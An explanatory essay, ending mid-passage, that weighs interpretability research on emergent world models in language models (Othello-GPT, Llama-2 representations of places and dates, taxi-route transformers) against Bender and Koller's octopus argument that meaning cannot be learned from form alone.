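# Emergent world models as evidence against the octopus argument

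## What the octopus argument claims and what could count against it

The octopus argument is a thought experiment about whether a machine can learn what language means by studying text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller concluded that it cannot. Their target was the language model, a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Researchers have since trained neural networks only on strings of symbols and found, in the numbers the networks compute internally, information such as the positions of pieces on a game board or the location of a city. Such findings are called "emergent world models", and many people take them as evidence against Bender and Koller. Whether they are depends on what the argument claims, which is less obvious than it first appears.

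The paper grew out of what Bender described to Quanta Magazine (2025) as endless arguments on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. She said Koller had suggested that a peer-reviewed version would end the arguments, but the disagreement continued. Two years after publication, about half of the researchers who answered a survey of the field agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

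### The story

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

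O handles small talk well, since chat about the day mostly serves a social purpose and any coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks for improvements. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. At best, O has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and so sends the praise that B used to send about those. A may well accept the reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Here O would fail the Turing test (passing for human in a typed conversation).

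The story descends from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle grants that the room behaves perfectly but denies that it understands. Bender and Koller ask whether anyone could learn to behave that way from strings alone. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), still one of the most careful readings of their paper, the language-processing researcher Julian Michael warns against confusing the two arguments.

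### The definitions

By form, Bender and Koller mean any observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes, the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains every pair (e, i) such that a speaker can use e to evoke i. To understand an expression e is to retrieve i from it. Intents are always about something outside language, though the something need not be physical. A bank account counts, and so does a computer's file system or a world that exists only in the speaker's head.

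Between the expression and the intent stands a second relation,

C ⊆ E × S

which pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, the part of its meaning that stays constant across all its uses. Bender and Koller decline to choose among theories of what standing meanings are. They require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, for instance some way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. A speaker with intent i picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the occasion; the listener recovers s and then works out i from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's mind. One of their examples, which they take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, is a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The standing meaning of "Napoleon" gets the listener to a French emperor. Only the situation gets the listener to a hand tucked inside a coat.

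Bender and Koller's case that strings cannot teach either relation rests mainly on the thought experiments, with some support from research on children. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not pick up German from it, and infants learn the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from a recording. This support is weaker than it looks, because television pairs speech with pictures, and Bender and Koller allow that a machine might learn some meaning from text paired with pictures. If the children's failure carried over to machines, machines could not learn meaning that way either.

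### Java and the unlabelled photos

Fighting off a bear takes reasoning and inventiveness as well as language, so the paper adds two narrower tests that isolate the learning of meaning.

In a thought experiment about the programming language Java, a language model of any type is trained, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, compiled versions, or sample inputs and outputs for any particular program. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. The test is whether the model, given a program, can produce the output that running it would produce.

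In the English version of the thought experiment, a language model is trained on English text with no separate indication of what the speakers intended. It also gets a very large collection of unlabelled photos, but nothing connects any photo to any text. It is trained to predict form on the text, and its task on the photos can be anything that involves only photos. It is then tested on questions about a photo, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping, and the right answer is a number or a region of the picture.

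Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. The tests are unfair because of what the training data lack. The photo test has turned out to be a bolder claim than it must have seemed in 2020, because people can try to align separately learned representations of text and images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) is one of the works that take these attempts as evidence against the octopus argument.

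### Four claims in one

Readers who agree or disagree with "meaning cannot be learned from form" are often agreeing or disagreeing with different things. The paper contains at least four claims that evidence could bear on:

1. In open-ended conversation, the octopus will sooner or later give itself away.
2. Faced with real objects, the octopus could not pick out the one that a word refers to.
3. Form carries too little signal for a learner to recover C, the standing meanings.
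4. Form carries too little signal for a learner to recover M, the link from expressions to communicative intents.

Most people test the claim about conversation, but it is nearly impossible to refute. According to the paper, a form-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Koller defended the same idea in the online chat at the 2020 conference, which Michael quotes, arguing that unrestricted communication will eventually expose the learner. Passing any number of tests doesn't refute this, since a harder one may always exist. Bender added in the same chat that the point was to show what O's input lacks, not really whether O could fool A.

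Bender and Koller made one risky prediction. In an appendix, they had GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that this prediction failed, citing work that taught addition to small transformers (the network design behind most language models). Bender and Koller had chosen sums as a case that requires interpreting words in an external world, so they misjudged what a model cannot learn from form in at least one of their own examples.

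The claim about reference has the opposite problem, because it is trivially true when read literally. A text-only model cannot receive a picture of a coconut, so it cannot point to one. Someone has to link its words to things in the world, and the interesting question is how much linking is needed. Michael imagines an octopus that has worked out from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those six words refers to. It swims ashore and asks A to demonstrate them. After six demonstrations it can use "lavender" correctly, though nobody ever showed it anything lavender. Michael's answer is that it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender partly agreed in the chat, granting that a "toe hold" plus the structure in language can get a learner a long way.

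Graham Neubig, another participant, suggested measuring this by comparing the information needed to specify everything the model learned from text with the information needed to specify the final mapping onto the world. If a small mapping were enough to connect a large vocabulary to the world, the literal claim would still hold but would be much less interesting.

How much that would settle depends on the philosophical question of what makes a representation be about something in the world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is most persuasive if only causal or informational contact with the world can make it so. Someone who thinks a shared pattern of relations is enough has much less reason to accept the argument.

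A network that had recovered the standing meaning of every word in English would still need the situation and some idea of the speaker's mind to work out that the photographer wants a pose. Experiments on what networks represent internally can therefore count against the claim about C, which concerns standing meaning, while leaving the claim about M, which concerns intent, largely unaffected.

### What the authors concede

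Bender and Koller accept that language models learn grammar, word classes and which words have similar meanings. In their conclusion, they credit even the models of 2020 with learning "some reflection of meaning into the linguistic form", which they consider useful. In their terms, this reflection is incomplete in the way syntax is, capturing something about meaning without being meaning itself.

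Bender and Koller also answered the objection from internal representations before anyone had found a representation of a game board in a network. They wrote that neural representations are not standing meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not communicative intents, because nobody could correctly build a coconut catapult from them. They argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and an octopus that relied on memory would need infinitely many stored replies.

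These answers protect the argument, perhaps too well. Bender and Koller consider systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They say that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be right, but a critic can fairly ask what result would have led them to give up their conclusion instead. Their reply about interpretations is more useful because it identifies what is missing, which is some link between an internal state and the thing it stands for.

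### What "trained only on form" covers

The argument applies only to systems whose sole training task is to predict strings. On this account, text paired with images or with records of successful interaction could teach meaning, to the extent that the extra data reflect what speakers intended. Reading-comprehension exercises and sentence pairs with labels such as "entailed" also go beyond form, because people have declared what the labels stand for.

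The hardest case is the unit test, a short check that programmers write into their code to state what a function should return. GitHub is full of them, so the Java model would have seen inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could benefit only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret such tests, and that this would amount to partial grounding. Michael objects that no such equipment is necessary. A model that has to continue the string "assertEquals(f(x)," must supply the value of f(x), so evaluating the function is part of predicting the next symbol. Michael's argument is the stronger one. In slides for *Neural language models*, a 2023 class at the University of Washington, Bender repeats the Java test but stipulates that the model doesn't understand what unit tests mean, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

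Outside such borderline cases, the restriction to strings limits which models the argument covers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that train mainly, but not exclusively, on predicting text. That description now fits practically every assistant in wide use, because developers also train them on images, adjust them with human ratings of their answers and reward them for code that runs. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on the word "delete", and they think this weakens the premise of the octopus story. They add that such feedback arrives mostly as text and changes the model only if developers later train on a record of it.

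Sensible advice about the bear from a current assistant is therefore very weak evidence against the argument, because a defender can credit the pictures or the ratings used in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was a purer case. The blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable bear advice from it, but only with carefully engineered prompts, and Michael suspects that the model was roughly recalling official wildlife guidance. Older and smaller models are better evidence than the best ones. If a network was trained only on strings, and a researcher can list everything in its training data, neither pictures nor ratings can explain what it learned. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of Othello moves.

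### Looking inside a network

A model can also give good answers from memory, whatever its training data, which is why much of the later evidence comes from examining the inside of models. A network turns each piece of a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues explain how such research works with a puzzle from child psychology. Maxi's chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and while Maxi is away, somebody moves it to the green one. Where will Maxi look? A model that answers "blue" may have tracked what Maxi believes, or the puzzle may have been in its training data.

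A researcher can run the model on many such stories, save the activations, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict from those numbers alone where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. If the probe is right about stories it was not trained on, the researcher can decode the information from the activations. This does not by itself show that the language model worked anything out, because a powerful enough probe may solve the puzzle by itself, and simple associations between words may also be enough for the probe to succeed. To check for the second possibility, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns four published analyses with static embeddings in place of the language model's activations. Static embeddings assign each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context.

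Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activations so that Maxi's encoded belief shifts from the blue cupboard to the green one, then let the model finish its answer. If the answer changes to the green cupboard, the encoded belief was helping to produce it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the information.

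A world model is more than either result on its own. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of the term, which requires only that the state of the world can be decoded from the activations, from a strong sense, which also requires the representation to be coherent, help cause the output and carry over to new situations. The strong sense is the one that matters for the octopus argument. A world model in this sense represents the process behind the data, and the language model uses it to make predictions. In the Maxi case, it would have to include how beliefs change, so that the language model predicts that a Maxi who peeks through the window will look in the green cupboard. A static map, such as city coordinates that a probe can decode, is at most one part of such a world model.

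Bender and Koller's reply about interpretations applies to all of this. "Green" is the name the researcher gave to a pattern in the numbers by labelling the stories. An intervention weakens that reply by showing that the pattern has a causal role in the model whatever anyone calls it, but it does not connect the pattern to a real cupboard.

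## A game board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether such a network only memorises correlations between symbols or also represents the process that produced them. They cited Bender and Koller for the view that learning to predict sequences is inherently limiting.

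In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The same disc can change colour many times in one game, so a list of moves shows which squares have discs, but working out their colours is harder.

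### Training on moves alone

Players can place discs on 60 squares, and Li and colleagues gave each square its own symbol, so a game is a "sentence" of at most 60 symbols. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 activations per symbol in each layer. It started from random numbers, with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours, and it never received a board, the rules or the colour of a disc. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random. They trained another on four-fifths of about 140,000 human championship games and kept the rest for testing.

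The network trained on random games chose an illegal next move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%, which memorised games cannot explain.

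### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up. Their nonlinear probe had an extra layer, which let it do more computation of its own. The table gives the lowest error rate each probe reached at any layer of the model.

| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
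|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The 1.7% error rate did not convince the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activations might be just a compressed copy of the move list, and a nonlinear probe might be powerful enough to work out the board from that list. The same kind of probe had an error rate of around 26% at every layer of the untrained network. This only partly answers her objection, because training could have put the move list into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

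The intervention is better evidence. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6 and the researchers want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They calculate how the activations would have to shift for the probe to read "black", shift them slightly, and repeat:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the probe's reading, B′ is the altered board, L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α is the step size. Later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves, which partly restore the old board, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, then let the network finish its prediction.

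If the altered board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N choices and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game, the average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 2.59 without it and 0.06 with it.

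Decoding alone could not have shown this because, as Beckmann and Queloz point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), any network that predicts a complex process well will contain internal states that correlate with variables in that process. Li and colleagues trained their probe on board positions and never on the network's choices, so an edit that changed only the probe's output would not be expected to produce the legal moves for the altered board. The most persuasive evidence comes from the impossible boards, which no list of moves leads to. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for these boards, yet it still picked them out almost perfectly.

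### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. Linear probes then read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so predicting legal moves requires separating the mover's discs from the opponent's, but not knowing their colours. A probe for colour would have to swap its answers on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels worked even on a single-layer version of the network.

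The new labels also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with a single addition at each layer, which pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

This result changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence, especially after she and some collaborators tried to refute it and failed. It also partly addresses the suspicion that researchers read their own categories into a network, because the obvious human labels, black and white, fitted badly, while the labels that matter for predicting the next move worked.

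### What Yuan and Søgaard aligned

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8% to 6.2% on random games and 22% to 37% on championship games.

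Yuan and Søgaard's more ambitious claim is that the models reach "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", which they present as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's view that a model trained only on text cannot answer questions about pictures. The method does not support this. Yuan and Søgaard ran two models on the same games and learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In the unsupervised version, they trained the map without labeling which activations belonged together, adjusting it until another network could no longer distinguish mapped activations from genuine ones. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction.

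This comparison is between networks trained on move lists, not between a network and a board or a picture of one. Two octopuses that tapped the same cable might well develop similar codes, but translating between the codes would not connect either octopus to the islands. Nobody gave these models a photo and asked questions about it, either.

The unsupervised similarities are also lower than the headline figure of 99%, ranging from 72.6% to 97.2%. They come from models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time on random games. What these models had in common was therefore not yet a working grasp of Othello. Yuan and Søgaard compare the models with the board in only one place, using examples where the symbol most similar to a model's preferred move belongs to a neighbouring square. These examples suggest the models had learned something about the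 layout, which the earlier probes had already shown more rigorously.

### A board made of local rules

Another objection is that the board, though present in the activations, may not amount to a coherent model. Mitchell describes a 2024 blog post in which Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". They found single neurons (units within a layer) that behave like narrow rules. One neuron's rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now count as "yours". Some rules are wrong in some positions and some contradict each other, but the sum of many rules is nearly always right.

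Mitchell writes that if Lin and colleagues are correct, the network is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets. It predicts accurately, but it is not compact and could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically by fitting small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's behaviour. In layer 5, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons that detect one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a square legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the probability that the network gave the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a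 different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore have the effects that the trees predict, but in most positions the network had other ways of identifying the move as legal.

These findings weaken the case for an internal board less than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Singh and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which the earlier layers work out the board and layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. We should expect a collection of local patterns in the later stage, because a move in Othello is legal if any one of eight straight lines contains the right pattern. Singh and colleagues also removed the directions that their linear probe used to read the board and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options, so a linear probe could not read a second copy of the board from what remained.

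The objection has more force against the earlier stage. A person would track the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to take shortcuts. They also found that in the second half of a game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. The board still matters late in the game, though, since editing it then cut the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

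Othello-GPT probably has no compact algorithm for playing through a game, but Bender and Koller's argument does not depend on whether a learner's methods are elegant. The network's rules refer to who owns which disc, and no symbol in the training data represents ownership.

### Stricter tests

A model's ability to predict legal next moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full, yet it contains no information about the board.

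They propose two stricter tests. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two different lists of moves that lead to the same board. Distinction tests whether, when two lists lead to different boards, the network allows the continuations that tell those boards apart. They sampled 30 continuations at a time and counted a move as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A pair of lists failed the compression test if there was even one mismatch.

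Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks suggested was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But no network scored above 0.50 on the compression test, where 1 is perfect, and a map reconstructed from one network's routes contained physically impossible streets.

Othello-GPT did much better when trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues tested the original networks of Li and colleagues and concluded that the version trained on random games "recovers the true world model". It scored 0.98 on compression, and on distinction it scored 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures.

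Part of that failure may come from the test. Experts avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them well will give many legal moves a probability below 1%, which the test treats as forbidden. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence of the failure, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal. When they replaced 10% of moves at random, only 5% of the championship version's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the random-games version.

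The championship network was also trained on far fewer games. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained from scratch on 200,000 random games made illegal moves 14% to 21% of the time, while models trained on a smaller number of championship games did so 4% to 6% of the time. The comparison is rough because expert games are more predictable, but it suggests that a shortage of data explains some of the championship network's weakness. Human writing still resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people choose their sentences for a purpose.

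In a later and less favourable study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They trained their own networks on the game, then trained them a little further on 100 positions labelled 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that the same board always got the same label. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at the networks' predictions for other positions. A network that uses the board should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its predictions for different boards should vary independently.

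Learning Othello first did not help the transformer. It scored 0.703 on treating identical boards alike and 0.624 on telling different boards apart, while a transformer that had never seen a game scored 0.708 and 0.843. Its guesses for different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

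This is a limitation, but there are three reasons not to conclude that the board is absent. First, the same study trained networks to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. A transformer that had already learned Othello answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Second, the transformer was the exception, because the four other network designs in the study got better at treating identical boards alike after learning the game. Third, the score for telling boards apart counts two boards that differ by one disc as different. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to make similar guesses for such boards, and would lose points for it. None of this explains why the transformer failed to treat identical boards more alike.

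The most plausible reading is that training on moves produces an accurate board representation that the model uses, but one shaped by the task of finding the next legal move. Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme case in physics. They trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict forces, it produced a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

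### How far a board game resembles language

The closest counterpart to the Othello experiment in Bender and Koller's paper is the Java test. A list of moves is like a program, and the board is the state that results from running it. Othello-GPT learned what moves do to the board from lists of moves alone. A move's effect follows the same rules in every game, so it is the nearest thing in Othello to a standing meaning. To that extent, the experiment is evidence against the claim that form carries too little signal to recover standing meanings.

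But Othello makes the task unusually easy. The moves completely determine the board, and Li and colleagues note that it is straightforward to write a program that computes the board from them. Text does not determine the world in this way, so even from a thousand messages about coconuts, we could not work out how many there are or where they lie.

Every game in the training data is also legal, whereas text contains mistakes, lies and fiction, so a learner has to work out which sentences to trust. No collection of text covers the world as densely as 20 million games cover Othello. After training on 2 million random games, Yuan and Søgaard's models still chose illegal moves 8% to 17% of the time, even though the game's rules fit into a paragraph.

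Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, separates the question of whether language models understand human language from the question of whether that gives them an understanding of the world. He starts with well-defined systems such as games because they are the easier case. In Othello the two questions are nearly the same, since the moves imply everything there is to know about the board.

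The largest difference between Othello moves and language is that the moves are not meant to communicate. A program picked the moves in the 20 million games at random, and the championship players chose theirs to win, not to tell their opponents something. Othello-GPT therefore shows that a network can learn a hidden state from sequences alone, but it does not test Bender and Koller's claim about communicative intent. It also leaves open whether ordinary text, which was not written to record the state of anything as well defined as an Othello board, contains enough information for a network to recover facts about the real world.

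## Places and dates recovered from text

Ordinary text contains enough information for a network to learn roughly where places are and when people lived. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* using Llama-2, a family of Meta language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used the base models, which Meta had trained only to predict text, so Bender and Koller's argument applies in full to these models.

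### Fitting a map to the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contain places, each with its latitude and longitude. The others pair historical figures with the year they died, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They ran every name through a model and saved the activations at the end of the name. On part of each list, they then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

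Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and W holds the probe's weights. The first term measures how far the probe's predictions, AW, are from the true values. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

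The table gives R² for the 70-billion-parameter model on names that were not used to train the probe. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| List | Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
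| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Locations in the New York dataset were hard to predict because most of its entries are obscure, but the score still rose from 0.219 in the smallest model to 0.359 in the largest. Asking the model where a place is, instead of giving it only the name, made almost no difference.

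### A map in the model or in the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a possible problem with their own result. Suppose the activations contained only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe could give "is in France" a weight of 46 and "is in Kenya" a weight of 0, and would then put every French town at 46 degrees north. The plotted predictions would look like a map, but the model would represent only which country each place is in. The probe would have learned where the countries lie from the coordinates the researchers gave it.

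A high R² cannot rule this out. *World Properties without World Models* calculates that a predictor that always guesses the average position of a place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 models.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore refitted the probe with whole countries left out. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents how places lie relative to one another, while the probe memorises the conversion into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that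 a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, with regions that cut across borders, could produce the same result.

Leaving out whole continents is a harsher test. In *World Properties without World Models*, every representation failed it, including those from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which gave worse predictions than a constant guess at the average position. This failure doesn't show that there is no map, because a map with the right shape in the wrong place would also fail.

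Another experiment in the same study is better evidence on whether the model represents only each place's country. It removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Within countries, the new predictions still correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The model therefore represents more than the country, although country accounts for most of the world map's accuracy.

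### Neurons and interventions

To find out whether the model uses the map, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" whose activity tracks the location or date of many kinds of things. They then gave the smallest model prompts about a song, a film and a book, each ending in "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Holding one time neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works.

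They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time. Without one of the space neurons, some of the model's largest losses came at phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". Without the time neurons, many of the largest losses came at the titles of songs and albums, where it is less obvious how a date would help.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses what the probe found. This overstates the evidence, because their intervention covers only one neuron and three titles, and they did not try to change where the model places any city.

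In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did change the encoded positions of cities, in the much smaller model GPT-Neo. They edited the activations for a city's name and had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in. Moving the encoded position away from the true one cut accuracy almost to zero, but moving it closer raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy may have collapsed simply because the edits damaged the activations.

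A more specific test edited GPT-Neo's activations to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires. A classifier that read the country from the model's final activations then gave Argentina and Brazil higher scores and Japan a lower one, but not by enough to change the answer. The edits to Othello-GPT, by contrast, changed the network's moves. The best results for space concern the arrangement of objects rather than geography. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits to the encoded positions of objects succeeded in 446 of 600 cases, though in only 5 of 100 for "behind".

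### Marcus's objection

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote in the abstract of their first version that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models", and pointed out that the extracted map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. His co-author Ernest Davis suggested asking the model how far one of these misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. He bet that the answer wouldn't reflect the misplacement, which would mean that the model isn't using the map. Davis also complained that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle.

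The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 claims only the "basic ingredients of a world model". In it, Gurnee and Tegmark concede that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic, causal world model. Marcus was right about the first abstract, and the evidence supports the narrower claim that replaced it.

Davis's complaint about longitude is weaker because it concerns the probe. The researchers had fitted the probe to numbers between −180 and 180, so it could hardly have produced anything else. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a representation that wraps around. They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In all but one model, a linear probe could place objects on the celestial sphere, with typical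 errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A sphere also described the activations better than a flat chart with a seam.

His bet about use looks better. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked models directly for the coordinates of these objects, with time to reason, the models typically got over 70% of them right to within one degree. These answers are far more precise than the sphere in the activations, so the models probably don't get them from it. On prompts about other matters, such as a star's age or its role in mythology, the sphere almost disappeared from the main directions of variation. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use it for.

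### Where the geometry comes from

Marcus also objected, with good reason, that the finding was not new. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) wrote in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took 50 large US cities, measured how similar the contexts were in which three newspapers mentioned them, and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The correlation with the real map was between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the newspaper. When 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a blank sheet, their average placements scored 0.56 on the same measure. Louwerse and Zwaan got 0.32 when they used only counts of how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other.

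Word statistics also predict much of the variation in location on Gurnee and Tegmark's own list of world places. The fixed word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on it. Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and places further west had vectors closer to the names of American universities. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which remove the ambiguity over which Paris or London a name refers to, reached 0.79. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored about 0.9 on the same places. It was also more precise, with a typical error of 760 kilometres against 2,450.

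*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why counts of word pairs produce such orderly shapes. The months of the year are the simplest case.

1. Count how often each pair of months appears close together in Wikipedia, and compare this with chance. If P_i and P_j are the frequencies of two months and P_ij is how often they appear together, their score is M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j). The score is zero at chance level and positive above it.
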